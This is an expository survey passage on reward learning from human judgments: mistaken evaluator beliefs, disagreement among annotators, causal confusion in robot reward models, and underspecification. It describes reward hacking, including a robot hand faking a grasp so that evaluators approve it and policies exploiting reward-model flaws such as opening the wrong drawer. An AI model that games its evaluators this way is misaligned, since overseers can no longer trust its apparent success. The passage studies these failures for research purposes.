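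Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, propose improving the inference instead. Their learner models what the evaluator believes the AI system did and interprets the verdict in light of that belief. Suppose this model correctly predicts that evaluators who see the fake grasp from the front will mistake it for a real one. Their approval is then evidence that they value grasping, and the fake should get no credit because the robot grasped nothing. The learner predicts the same verdict as before but infers a different reward.

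Some ambiguity can remain even with a correct model of the evaluator's beliefs. If a code reviewer never notices a certain security flaw, it is impossible to tell from those verdicts how much the flaw would matter to the reviewer. It might be possible if the same reviewer marks down the flaw in shorter programs, where it is easy to spot. Lang and Forré characterize this ambiguity mathematically and give conditions under which it disappears. They also introduce a weaker requirement, called covering, so that the learner does not need an exact model of the evaluator's beliefs. They suggest building suitable models from large pretrained AI models.

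Modeling evaluators' beliefs has an advantage over guessing a whole planner, because researchers can partly check those beliefs by asking evaluators what they think the robot is doing. But a wrong belief model can reverse the inference. If the learner assumed that the evaluators knew the grasps were fake, it would infer that they like fake grasps.

An AI system may also change what people choose, which adds another ambiguity. Armstrong and Mindermann consider people who buy a product after seeing a manipulative advertisement. They may really want the product, or the advertisement may have overridden what they want. Predicting the purchases perfectly would not show which explanation is right.

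### Predicting behavior and inferring mental states

*The Inversion Problem* (Kleinberg et al., 2023) argues that this difficulty arises almost everywhere that developers train algorithms on human behavior. Developers can record behavior, but they usually care about a mental state behind it, such as a preference or an expert's considered opinion. The paper uses the term "inversion" for working back from the behavior to the mental state. Sonar requires a similar step. A submarine's instruments record how long a sound takes to return. However many echoes they record, the crew still needs physics, including the effects of temperature and salinity on the speed of sound, to turn that time into a distance.

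The paper's main example is an imaginary smart pantry that learns its owner's eating habits and orders food to match. It reliably keeps milk in stock. However, the owner will eat any Doritos within reach, and has limited this by buying only small bags. The pantry starts ordering large bags, then more of them. Its predictions are excellent because the owner eats all the Doritos it orders, but the owner ends up eating far more than they want to.

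Kleinberg et al. also describe an audit of Facebook by Agan and colleagues. In the United States, the feed ranked posts by friends of a different race lower, and in India it ranked posts by friends of a different religion lower. Both differences remained after the auditors accounted for users' interest in the content. When asked, users valued these posts about as much as posts by friends of their own race or religion. The ranking of suggested new friends, whom people choose more deliberately, did not show this pattern. In a separate laboratory experiment, time pressure seemed to increase the bias. These results fit the explanation that the feed had learned from people's automatic reactions.

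Experts make mistakes too. Radiologists may make as many as 25% more errors at the end of a shift than at the beginning, and an algorithm that predicts their readings perfectly will also predict the errors they make when tired. Baseball umpires call strikes over a rough oval, although the rule book defines a rectangle, so a model that imitates an umpire perfectly would get the rules wrong. An umpire's errors are unusually easy to identify because anyone can look up the correct strike zone.

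For preferences, the paper suggests comparing behaviors that differ in how automatic they are. Clicking on an article takes less thought than reading it to the end or writing a comment, and a large gap between these measures suggests that clicks may be misleading. The paper also suggests surveying a small group carefully and using the results to interpret a much larger set of behavioral data. If a survey found that 50-year-olds regret eating Doritos and young athletes do not, a pantry could treat the two groups differently without asking every owner. Neither method is complete. Giving more weight to deliberate behavior reduces a bias but does not remove it, and going further would require mathematical models of psychology that mostly do not exist yet.

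Partial inversion can still be useful. Search engines improved when their designers accounted for people's tendency, measured in eye-tracking studies, to click on results near the top of the page. This corrected one known error without explaining most of how users think.

The paper defines preferences as what people would choose if they chose more deliberately and consciously, which is a normative assumption in Armstrong and Mindermann's sense. The assumption seems right for the Doritos, but less obviously right for someone who tells a survey that they want more documentaries because it sounds respectable, and then happily watches comedies every night. The automatic choice could be the better guide to this person's preferences, and behavior alone does not show whether to trust the survey answer or the viewing. A language model that can give plausible reasons for people's choices may have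 learned many of the assumptions that people use in such cases, but its developer would still be relying on those assumptions.

### If values are nothing beyond judgments

The argument so far assumes that people's judgments can be mistaken. A critic could deny this, because a person who wants soup would behave identically in every situation to one who wants salad but always picks soup by mistake. Perhaps, then, there is no difference between them, and the second description is just a perverse way of saying that someone likes soup.

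Ordinary mistakes, by contrast, are exposed by another judgment from the same person. The evaluators would withdraw their approval of the robot hand if they saw it from the side, and the owner of the pantry regrets the empty bags. The critic can therefore say that a person's values consist in their judgments, and that an error is a conflict among those judgments. This explains everyday mistakes without a hidden reward function that behavior might fail to reveal.

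Whether a perfect predictor of human judgments can have the wrong values depends on which judgments count. If every recorded verdict counts as correct, a reward model that predicts them all has the values right by definition. On that view, the fake grasp was exactly what the evaluators valued until somebody added the white lines, though the evaluators themselves would surely reject that description. If their later, better-informed verdicts count as well, a model can predict the recorded ones perfectly and still have the values wrong. A model that predicted every verdict in every situation would predict both the approval of the fake grasp and its later withdrawal, but it would still need a rule for which to follow.

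Some philosophers look for that rule in what a person's values imply. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constructivism in metaethics* (2017) describes constructivism as the view that truths about what we should do depend on what rational agents would agree to under specified conditions. This is meant to keep those truths independent of people's actual judgments. Schwartz and Velasco (2019) start from Sharon Street's version, in which a claim about what we should do is true if it follows from the practical point of view, roughly the standpoint of someone who already values things and has to decide how to act.

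Suppose a patient cares above all about avoiding a side effect, misreads 1 in 50 as rarer than 1 in 100, and picks the worse drug. A perfect predictor of the patient's choices would predict that pick, even though the patient's values favor the other drug. So even if values come entirely from the person who holds them, a perfect predictor can get them wrong. A system could do the arithmetic correctly for the patient, but it would first have to decide which judgments express what the patient cares about and which are mistakes, which is again the division between reward and planner.

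David Lewis (2009), in *Dispositional theories of value*, defines a value as whatever we would be disposed to value under ideal conditions. A model that perfectly predicts everyday judgments could then be wrong about values when people judge under less than ideal conditions, such as when a radiologist is tired or an evaluator has a bad camera angle.

This definition would make Armstrong and Mindermann's problem much smaller. Their learner can predict what the person would do in every situation, so if some of those situations are ideal, it could infer the person's values from the judgments made there. Someone would only need to specify which situations are ideal. The learner cannot work this out from behavior, since people also make judgments when they are tired, flattered or misinformed, and nothing in the judgments marks one set of conditions as ideal. The specification is a normative assumption,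 though perhaps an easier one to agree on than a full theory of human error. In practice, nobody can collect judgments from people who are fully informed and perfectly calm, so a developer could not train or test a reward model on them.

Lewis also asks who "we" are. Two people with the same information and plenty of time to think may still value different things.

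## One reward score for people who disagree

Suppose 100 people compare two answers. Fifty-one find A slightly better than B, the other 49 find A gravely harmful, and everyone picks the answer they prefer. A reward model gives each answer a single score, and under the Bradley–Terry formula it fits these choices by scoring A higher than B by ln(0.51/0.49), or about 0.04. The model then predicts a 51% chance that a randomly chosen person from this group picks A, which is exactly right.

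A gap of 0.04 would describe a person who can hardly choose between the answers and would pick B 49 times out of 100, but nobody in this group is like that. The score comes closest to the view of the 51 people who think the difference is small, but only by coincidence, since the gap would still be 0.04 if they thought A was far better.

Weighing how much people care would reverse the result. If each of the 51 values A 1 point more than B, and each of the 49 values B 50 points more than A, then B is better by about 24 points on average. A developer who always serves the answer the reward model scores highest would still serve A to everyone.

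### What the choices leave out

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects people's choices but is missing from the reward model's input. Here the hidden context is the identity of the person choosing, but it could also be the day of the week or the instructions a rater received.

In the paper's main example, a company trains a college-admissions chatbot on feedback from its customers, who mostly have high incomes. Most of these customers prefer answers that leave out the Pell Grant, a US aid program for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to leave it out. If 80% of students find the information a minor nuisance and 20% need it to afford college, leaving it out is probably worse on average, even though it wins 80% of the comparisons.

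Anonymous choices do not show whether people disagree. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) describes three populations that would all split 50–50 between A and B. In one, everyone is torn and may answer differently each time. In another, half the people firmly prefer A and half firmly prefer B. In the third, nobody has a preference, but the interface makes them pick. A developer might want to average out the noise in the first case, personalize in the second, and ask a better question in the third, but no test on the anonymous choices can reliably tell the cases apart.

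Asking the same person twice would help distinguish a firmly divided population from a torn one. In the firmly divided population, two strangers disagree half the time, but nobody disagrees with their own earlier answer. In the torn population, both rates are one half. Letting people abstain would reveal the third case. The repeat test assumes that people don't just repeat the first answer from memory. It also would not show that the 49 care far more than the 51 if both groups always stick to their choice. The survey *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) mentions another possible clue to intensity, how long people take to choose.

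### Borda count

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that a reward model trained in the ordinary way on comparisons with hidden context ranks options by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by the average probability that a person prefers it to another option. The theorem assumes that people compare all pairs equally often and that the model can give each option any score.

Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025), in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*, illustrate the rule with five people choosing a color. Two rank red first, then green, then blue. Three rank blue first, then red, then green. Red wins 7 of the individual comparisons, blue wins 6 and green wins 2, so red has the highest Borda count, although three of the five people like blue best. Fitting Bradley–Terry rewards to these choices gives the following predictions:

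| Comparison | People who prefer the first color | Prediction from the fitted rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Red or blue | 40% | 58% |
| Red or green | 100% | 82% |
| Blue or green | 60% | 78% |

Each option's predicted win rates have the correct average, even though each prediction is wrong. Red's actual win rates of 40% and 100% average 70%, and so do the predicted 58% and 82%. The averages must match at the best fit, because if red's average prediction were too low, raising red's score would improve the fit. An option's average prediction rises with its score, so the scores are in the same order as the Borda counts.

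Without green, blue would beat red by three votes to two. Adding green changes nobody's opinion of red and blue, but it puts red first because everyone prefers red to green. The rule also rewards tactical answers. If the three people who like blue best falsely said they preferred green to red, red's total would fall to 4 and blue would win. A model that predicted those answers well would have learned people's tactics as well as their actual preferences.

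The reward model in the color example does not predict perfectly. Its ranking gets 10 of the 15 individual choices right, and a ranking with blue first would get 11. If a reward model matched every choice probability exactly, its scores would agree with both the Borda counts and the majority in each pair. A developer with enough data could therefore notice that something was wrong with the color model. In the example with 51 and 49 people, the fit is exact, so the developer would have no such sign of a problem.

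Borda count also ignores how strongly people feel, except where this changes how they rank the options. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that the fitted order still matches average utility if hidden context adds the same kind of independent variation to every option. The Pell Grant example violates this condition because one option matters enormously to some students and very little to the rest. Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that no method can always recover the order of average utilities from comparisons alone. They consider ignoring strength of feeling only partly a defect, since a system that catered to whoever had the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

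### Training on two conflicting standards

Siththaranjan and colleagues studied this effect in language models using a public Anthropic dataset in which raters judged half the comparisons by helpfulness and half by harmlessness. The reward model's input doesn't include which standard applied, so the standard is hidden context. They then tested whether each model scored a harmful answer above a safe one on jailbreak prompts, which people write to trick chatbots into giving harmful answers.

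The model trained only on helpfulness scored the harmful answer higher 52.4% of the time, and the one trained only on harmlessness did so 3.7% of the time. However, the harmlessness model's accuracy on helpfulness was no better than chance. A model trained on both halves was 68.2% accurate on helpfulness but scored the harmful answer higher on 25.1% of the jailbreak prompts.

Their proposed method, distributional preference learning, gives each response a range of possible scores instead of one. It trains the model so that a score drawn from the chosen response's range is likely to beat one drawn from the rejected response's range. A wide range suggests that something hidden affects how people judge the response. In one version, the responses explained 89% of the variation in scores for the helpfulness data and 77% for the harmlessness data, but only 53% for the two combined, so the method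 detected the conflict between the two standards without any labels for them.

Ranking responses by the average of their range led both versions of the method to rank harmful answers higher more often than the ordinary model did. Ranking them by the bottom 1% of the range cut the rate from 32.1% to 13.4% in the better version, with no loss of helpfulness accuracy. This works for jailbreaks because harmlessness should act almost as a veto. On a contested political question, the same rule could let a small group that detests an answer outweigh a large group that likes it.

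### Whose opinions the scores reflect

A reward model that predicted its annotators perfectly would still reflect only those annotators. Gârbacea (2026) points out in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* that developers train on the choices of a few thousand people and deploy the resulting models to billions.

*Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) measured whose opinions seven open reward models reflect. The study had each model score every possible answer to a set of survey questions, converted the scores into shares that add up to 100%, and compared these with the answers of different demographic groups. How well the shares matched people's answers overall depended mostly on the model, but the order of groups from best to worst matched was fairly consistent across models, with an average rank correlation of 0.67. The best matches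 were with people from the American South and people with less formal education. Describing a group in the prompt did little to bring the scores closer to that group's views.

These results show a pattern of agreement but not where it came from. The conversion also affects the measure, since a model that scores all answers about equally will seem to agree with any evenly divided group. Elle collected most of the data in the third quarter of 2024, so newer models may differ.

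### Looking for groups behind the choices

A developer could try to find the groups behind the disagreement and give each its own reward function. In *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025) train a small set of reward models so that the share of models preferring one response matches the share of people who do. This method requires no information about who made each choice. The sets matched the shares of people better than any single fixed ranking could.

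A model can match the shares without recovering people's preferences, because infinitely many mixtures of preferences can produce the same shares. Suppose a school asks parents about strict, moderate and lenient rules on phones. Half the parents rank them in that order and half in the reverse order, so every pair splits 50–50. A model could instead learn two reward functions, one that ranks moderate first, then strict, then lenient, and one that ranks lenient first, then strict, then moderate. An equal mix of the two predicts the same 50–50 splits, but neither matches any parent's ranking. The mix also makes the strict rules look like the compromise that nobody ranks last, when the real compromise is the moderate rules.

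Asking parents to pick their favorite of the three would expose the mistake, because the reward functions predict that half would choose the moderate rules, but no parent would. *Learning Correlated Reward Models* (2025) proves more generally that, under one standard model of choice, choices among three options can reveal how people's scores for different options vary together, while pairwise comparisons cannot. Distributional preference learning avoids having to estimate this by assuming that the scores of two responses vary independently. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) proves that, without information about annotators, no method from a broad class that includes ordinary loss minimization can reliably estimate how widely people differ on a pair.

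Other methods summarize a person's judgments as a value profile, or infer hidden components that seem to explain many people's choices. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, warn that a component which predicts comparisons well may not correspond to a stable value, a community or a social group. Even when the groups are known, a model can fit the overall data well and still make large errors about each group. In their example, 80% of one group and 20% of an equally large group choose an option. A model that reverses the two figures still predicts the overall 50% perfectly.

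They suggest checking whether a component reappears when researchers resample the data, whether it predicts answers to new questions, and whether it predicts better than simple facts about people or a few of their earlier answers. A component that passes all three checks might still have the wrong label, so they also recommend checking the label with people.

### Choosing an aggregate

A defender of ordinary reward models could reply that nobody meant the score to represent any one person's values, just as an election result need not match any voter's opinions. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, describe the fitted reward as the utility of a "mythical user" who best explains everyone's comparisons. It doesn't seem to be a defect in itself that no real person has those tastes. But the score then has to be a good way to settle disagreements, and there are several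 ways to settle them.

In the color example, Bradley–Terry training puts red first. Many developers instead replace the votes on each pair with the majority's choice before training. Halpern and colleagues explain in their survey that this ranks options by how many majority contests they win, which puts blue first. Ranking by average utility could put either color first, depending on how much people care. Some rules also take into account how benefits are spread. If one answer gives everyone 2 points and another gives half the people 3 and half 1, the averages are equal, but a rule that multiplies people's points ranks the first answer higher.

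Majorities sometimes prefer red to blue, blue to green and green to red. No single score can represent this circle. Maura-Rivero and colleagues propose a maximal lottery, which picks options at random, with probabilities chosen so that no other lottery would get more votes in a head-to-head contest. If the three majorities are equally large, each color gets a one-third chance.

Predictive accuracy can rule out some aggregates. The survey describes a proof by Ge and colleagues that a reward model limited to a weighted sum of fixed features can rank a response that every annotator prefers below the alternative. That is a prediction error, and no reasonable voting rule would produce that ranking. But accuracy does not settle which rule to use when different rules give different results from the same correct predictions. In the example with 51 and 49 people, a developer who follows the majority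 should serve A, and one who maximizes average utility should serve B. *The Sign Estimator* (2025) adopts average utility, partly because economists use it to assess welfare. This choice assumes that one person's points are comparable with another's, which no number of comparisons could establish.

Even a developer who has chosen to maximize average utility may not be able to do it. Gölz and colleagues study people whose choices follow the Bradley–Terry model but whose utilities differ. Suppose people pick the better of two answers 99.3% of the time when the two are at opposite ends of the utility scale. With one comparison per person, their bound implies that no method can guarantee more than about 40% of the best possible average utility. Maximal lotteries come close to the best available guarantee when choices are this consistent. Standard RLHF has a weaker guarantee, which gets much worse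 when training keeps the policy near a reference model. DPO has the same problem because, as *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) puts it, the method contains no theory of "whose preferences count".

### A reward model for each person

Gârbacea argues that developers should avoid aggregating where they can. A personalized reward model could score A higher for the 51 people and B higher for the 49. Few people will make enough comparisons to train their own model from scratch, so most methods treat each person's rewards as a mix of a few shared components and estimate that mix from a handful of choices. Gârbacea cites gains of 15–30% over non-personalized models on LaMP, a benchmark of personalized language tasks.

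Training a separate reward model for each group takes less data per person than personalization, but it misses differences within the group. Developers can instead train a set of reward models that matches the overall share of people with each preference. They don't need to know who holds which preference to do this, but they must still decide which model to use for each user. Personalization avoids that choice by fitting the reward to each user, but it requires detailed information that someone could use to manipulate them.

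Personalization does not correct a person's own mistakes, such as when a low-income student skips an answer about the Pell Grant without knowing what the grant is. It may also affect the preferences it is supposed to follow, since people who see only what they already like have fewer chances to change their minds. Gârbacea proposes exposing users to other views, but someone has to decide how much exposure is enough.

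Personalization works best when an answer affects only the person who receives it. If the 49 object to A because it harms other people, giving A only to the 51 does not meet their objection. Gârbacea would personalize tone and level of detail, add safeguards on sensitive topics, and keep the same standards for everyone on factual accuracy and harm to others. People will disagree about where these limits fall, such as whether a joke about religion is a matter of tone or a harm. Gârbacea suggests setting the limits through open deliberation that people can contest, which again means making one decision for people who disagree.

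## Robot rewards that pass the test set and fail in use

A reward model can get the values wrong even when the judges all agree and make no mistakes. Tien, He and colleagues (2022) showed this with simulated robots in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*. They generated their preference data from known reward functions, so they could compare each learned reward with the true one. The reward models predicted more than 92% of new comparisons correctly, but robots trained on them did much worse than robots trained on the true rewards.

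Causal confusion occurs when a reward model relies on a confound, such as the farm's sticker on the melons. The paper was the first systematic study of this problem in reward learning. Earlier reports were mostly anecdotal.

### Three simulated tasks

In the reaching task, a two-jointed arm moves its tip to a target. The true reward is lower the farther the tip is from the target and the more effort the arm uses. In the feeding task, a robot brings a spoonful of food to a person's mouth, and the reward depends on the spoon's distance from the mouth, where the food ends up and how gently the robot treats the person. In the itch-scratching task, a robot rubs a tool over a spot on a person's arm and must not press too hard.

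For each task, the researchers first trained an expert policy on the true reward. They then made the expert act at random for a share of the time that varied from 0% to 100%, which produced 324 motions of very different quality. They paired every motion with every other, which gave 52,326 comparisons, and used the true reward to pick the winner of each. They fitted a small neural network to these comparisons with the Bradley–Terry model and tested it on 1,770 comparisons among 60 other motions. Finally, they trained a new policy to maximize the network's scores.

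| Task | Pairwise accuracy on the test set | Success after training on the learned reward | Success after training on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Itch scratching | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

Tien and colleagues also checked whether training had simply failed to find behavior that the reward model scores highly, in which case the reward model might not be at fault. They scored both policies with the learned reward. In the feeding task, the policy trained on the learned reward averaged 277 and the policy trained on the true reward averaged 124. Under the true reward, the same two policies averaged −27 and 129. The other two tasks showed the same reversal, so training had found behavior that the reward models favored but that scored worse under the true reward.

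The same check gave the opposite result in an additional task, where a simulated cheetah has to run forward. With the largest dataset, the good policy scored much higher on the learned reward than the policy trained on that reward (816 against 191), so the trained policy's weak result was mostly a failure of training. The task's true reward was probably easier to learn because it depends almost entirely on forward speed, which was one of the reward model's inputs.

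### Why the feeding robot reached behind the head

Most of the training motions brought the spoon to the mouth from the front, where its signed and absolute distances from the mouth are equal. Behind the mouth, the signed distance is negative, while the absolute distance is still positive.

Suppose one spoon is 30 cm in front of the mouth and another is 10 cm in front. The absolute distance and the signed distance are both smaller for the second spoon. A third spoon, 20 cm behind the mouth, has an absolute distance of 20 cm and a signed distance of −20 cm. A robot that minimizes absolute distance would still choose the second spoon, but one that minimizes signed distance would choose the third.

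Tien and colleagues measured how the learned reward responded to small changes in each input and found that it had picked up the signed distance between the spoon and the mouth. A correct reward should rise as the spoon approaches the mouth and fall once the spoon has passed it, but this one kept rising as the spoon went past the mouth and behind the head. The same reward model correctly ranked feeding above spilling, and the test set did not reveal the error because the test motions, like the training motions, came mostly from the front.

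The reaching robot learned to fold its arm and spin. In the training data, high joint speeds were slightly more common in good motions, so the reward model gave speed a small positive weight. This made little difference at ordinary speeds. But a policy in training can produce speeds far outside the data, and at those speeds the reward for speed was enough to outweigh missing the target.

Tien and colleagues report that even some reward models with 99.5% accuracy led to bad policies. Still, none of these models was perfect on its test set, so the few errors could have explained the failures. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) reports a failure that test errors cannot explain. The researchers trained reward models on images of a robot handling one of two cubes, where the right choice was always the larger cube. In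 the pulling task, the larger cube was always red during training. The ordinary Bradley–Terry model got 100% of the in-distribution test comparisons right, but only 5% after the researchers swapped the colors, because it had learned to reward pulling the red cube.

### What makes the confusion worse

In the reaching task, the reward model's inputs included joint angles and speeds, which play no part in the true reward. Tien and colleagues found that removing these distractors greatly improved the resulting policy. Removing distractors did not help in the feeding task, where the reward model had misused a relevant feature, the position of the spoon relative to the mouth. A developer could therefore give a reward model only relevant inputs and still get the wrong reward.

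Larger networks did not reliably help either. In one comparison, a larger network matched the true reward better than a smaller one on the training motions, but worse on the motions that the optimized policy produced.

Noisy labels made the policies much worse without lowering test accuracy. The researchers simulated a judge who chooses between motions with Bradley–Terry probabilities instead of always picking the better one. This changed fewer than 3% of the labels. Noise can help a learner that has unlimited judgments of every pair, but here each pair had only one label.

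Hiding a relevant feature was especially harmful. When the reward model could not observe the food, the robot learned to bring the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food on the way, succeeding only 4% of the time. A policy with the same limited view succeeded 99% of the time when trained on the true reward. The failure therefore came from the reward model, which needed to observe the food to learn what made some motions better.

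In the itch-scratching task, the reward model failed even with more data, a larger network, no distractors, error-free labels and access to every relevant feature. Scratching depends on a combination of position, movement and force, and the model apparently learned simpler patterns instead. Performance improved sharply when the researchers added an input that directly indicated whether the robot had just scratched the itch.

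### Choosing comparisons that separate the features

The feeding robot's mistake depended on a gap in the data. If the data had included comparisons in which a motion with the spoon behind the head lost to one that fed the person, signed distance would have predicted many of them wrongly.

Collecting more data from the same source does not reliably fill such gaps. When Tien and colleagues increased the number of comparisons from 780 to 52,326, success rose from 6% to 60% in the feeding task, but only from 4% to 10% in reaching and from 0% to 1% in itch scratching. Hwang and colleagues found that going from 200 to 2,000 comparisons per task barely improved ordinary reward models' performance when colors were swapped.

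*Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (2025) argues that developers should deliberately vary the factors that usually occur together, because changing the reward model's architecture helps only to a limited extent. Hwang and colleagues' experiment offers some support. The larger cube was red in two of their four tasks and blue in the other two. Training one model on all four raised accuracy on the pulling task with swapped colors from 5% to 59%, although sharing information between tasks may also have helped in other ways.

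Their own method adds a short reason to each comparison, such as "the cube is larger", and trains the reward model to predict the choice mainly from the features that match the reason. This raised accuracy on pulling with swapped colors to at least 98%. In a version of the picking task without images, adding reasons to only a quarter of the comparisons raised accuracy from 54% to 78%. However, a computer generated all the reasons, and people may give vague or mistaken ones.

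Tien and colleagues also tried a simple form of active querying, in which the learner chooses which comparisons to ask about. They repeatedly took ten motions from the current policy, labeled comparisons between them and the older motions, and retrained both the reward model and the policy. After 50 rounds, test error was still low and the policy still performed poorly, possibly because it kept exploiting new flaws in the reward model as the labels corrected old ones. They describe this as a preliminary exploration.

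Chen, Toyer and Shkurti (2024), in *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning*, chose queries more carefully. In some of their tasks, an agent carries a glass of water across a grid to a goal. The water ripples while the agent moves and settles when it stops. Since the recorded agents usually stop at the goal, a reward model can mistake still water for success, and the agent can then earn reward by standing still anywhere. Their method picks the recording whose rank would most reduce the model's uncertainty, then collects comparisons until that recording has a place in a complete ranking. It had the highest average score on five of six tasks, but the statistical evidence was fairly weak because there were only five runs per task. Two other active methods were often no better than ordinary training.

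Active queries may work better if the learner can identify which features it is uncertain about. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Asking Smarter Questions*, studied a robot that learns first from demonstrations. For example, someone showing it how to carry coffee may steer carefully around a laptop but pay little attention to the distance from people. The robot detects that the demonstrations contain little information about this distance, discards what it had inferred about it, and asks the person to choose between motions that differ mainly in how close they come to people. In simulation, after five questions, the learned reward was 13% better at picking good motions than one learned with a standard active method.

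In a study with 12 participants, this approach also recovered the reward better than the standard one, and telling people which feature to focus on improved the result further. The researchers gave the robot the correct list of neglected features in that study, which made the task easier. More generally, the method needs a list of features that might matter. The robot could ask about the spoon's position behind the head only if someone had included a suitable measure of it in the list.

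### Failures that look like progress

Tien and colleagues used small networks with a few dozen numerical inputs. Newer reward models for robots start from large pretrained models and score how well a robot in a video follows a written instruction. Many learn from automatically generated estimates of progress instead of human comparisons, but they have the same problem of separating success from whatever usually accompanies it.

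These models can be very useful, but they can also fail completely. *RoboReward* (2026) reports that training a real robot arm on its model's scores raised success from 5% to 50% on a pick-and-place task and from 10% to 80% on opening a drawer. In an assembly task described in *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026), a vision-language model's predicted reward kept rising during training, but the policy never completed the task.

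A common test of these reward models is whether their scores rise during a video of a successful attempt. Liang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era*, point out that any score that rises with time would pass. They tested 27 evaluators on 1,117 videos of real robots, including many failures. The best evaluators judged finished attempts well, picking the most complete attempt at a task at least three quarters of the time, compared with less than half by chance. But no evaluator reliably lowered its score when a robot lost progress during an attempt. General-purpose models noticed dropped objects much more often than objects put in the wrong place. In one video, a robot that was supposed to put books back knocked over the shelf, and two of nine evaluators ended with a higher score than before the accident.

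Human judges notice many of these failures. Tian, Wu and Bajcsy (2026), in *Position*, compared three reward models with people's rankings of real robot attempts. The models agreed with people on 72% to 77% of comparisons for picking up and placing objects, but on only 52% to 62% for using tools, where guessing would give 50%. In one of their own videos, a robot lifts a lid and knocks it into a bowl it was told to avoid, and all three models still gave the attempt high scores. Missing information caused the spilled food in Tien and colleagues' experiment, but it is unlikely to be the whole explanation here, because the human judges had no touch or force data either.

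The closest modern counterpart to the feeding robot is a robot that opens the wrong drawer. In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) used scores from Robometer, a reward model trained partly on comparisons between attempts, to train a policy to open the middle drawer of a cabinet. *Robometer* (2026) gives examples in which the model correctly assigns low progress to smooth motions that violate the instruction, but in this task it often gave high scores to opening the upper drawer.

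Two standard checks did not reveal the problem. Before training, Robometer scored a random success above a random failure 85% of the time. When the failure was opening the wrong drawer, it did so only 54% of the time, but such failures were a small share of the total. During training, the success rate rose by 10 percentage points, but the rate of wrong-drawer openings rose by 11 points. When the researchers trained on the simulator's own record of task completion instead, success rose by 14 points and wrong-drawer openings by less than 2. On a physical robot, training with Robometer's scores raised the rate of wrong-drawer openings from 8% to 24%.

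The formula for the optimized policy explains why both outcomes became more common. Before training, 17% of attempts opened the right drawer, 14% opened the wrong one and 69% did neither. The average scores for these groups were 0.64, 0.61 and about 0.18. Suppose for simplicity that every attempt gets the average score for its group, and that β is 0.5. Multiplying each share by e^(reward/β) and rescaling gives 30% for the right drawer, 23% for the wrong one and 47% for neither. Both kinds of opening gain share because they score far higher than attempts that open neither drawer.

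A reward model could score every success above every failure and still make a particular failure more common. A test that only compares successes with failures cannot reveal that the model scores opening the wrong drawer far above doing nothing useful, although most people would presumably see no such advantage. Luo and colleagues propose checking, before any training, whether wrong-object attempts score above the attempts they would replace. This check correctly predicted the direction of the effect in all nine of their studies, and they made seven of the predictions before training.

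They also found a fix for training in simulation. After each attempt, the simulator returns every object the instruction doesn't mention to its starting position and redraws the images, and Robometer scores the new images. Opening the upper drawer then earns nothing, because the drawer is back where it started. Success rose by 14 points, while openings of the wrong drawer rose by only 2 points. The fix requires knowing which objects should not affect the score, much as the active queries require a list of features.

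Training on more failures could reduce the need for such case-by-case knowledge. Tian and colleagues urge robotics groups to stop discarding recordings of failed attempts. Showing one reward model examples of failures, with a score for each moment, improved its agreement with people by roughly 10% even on the hardest tasks. For *RoboFailAtlas*, Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) collected 124,354 simulated attempts, about 70% of them failures, and labeled part of the collection with what went wrong and when. Policies trained with the resulting reward model succeeded 51% of the time across five tasks, compared with 40% for policies whose reward model was trained without the failure labels. The reward model also separated success from failure almost perfectly on held-out attempts, but those attempts came from the same simulated tasks as the training data.

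## Reward models that agree on test data and disagree elsewhere

The reward model that learned to favor red cubes could have fit its training comparisons just as well by favoring the larger cube. Something other than the data must have determined which feature it learned to favor, perhaps that color is easier to detect in an image. If that factor can be as arbitrary as a network's random starting weights, two reward models trained the same way on the same data could reward different things.

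### One test score, many models

In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a training procedure underspecified if it could return many different predictors that do about equally well on held-out data from the training distribution. A developer who checks only performance on that data cannot tell them apart. Some may rely on the right features, but the procedure will not reliably return one of those.

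Underspecification differs from the case where the data favor the wrong rule. D'Amour and colleagues mention a skin-cancer classifier that relied on the ink marks doctors had drawn around lesions they thought cancerous. The marks may have carried information that the rest of the photographs lacked, so the most accurate predictor on those data had to use them, and every well-trained model would share the fault. When a procedure is underspecified, the data allow a good predictor, but models that differ only in their random seed (the number used to generate a computer's random choices) can fail in different ways.

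D'Amour and colleagues looked for this by repeatedly training systems for computer vision, medical imaging, language and health records, varying only details such as the random seed. The models scored nearly the same on ordinary tests, but in every application their results differed on stress tests, which use inputs designed to reveal a particular behavior.

In *Predicting is not Understanding*, Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad (2022) deliberately searched for such alternatives by training several networks on the same data and adding a penalty when two networks responded to the same changes in the input. On a set of questions about photographs, this produced three models that gave identical answers to most of the training and validation questions but relied on different parts of the picture. Teney and colleagues conclude that a developer cannot tell from in-distribution accuracy which model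 will do best on other kinds of data without making further assumptions. This follows almost directly from how the models are defined, since their accuracy is nearly the same. To choose among them, a developer needs data from another source or some knowledge of the task.

### Twenty-five reward models from one recipe

*Helping or Herding?* shows the same problem in language reward models. The researchers pretrained five copies of T5, a Google language model. The copies differed only in their seed, which determined their starting weights and the sample of text each one saw. They then fine-tuned each copy five times with different seeds, which gave 25 reward models for each task at each of three sizes.

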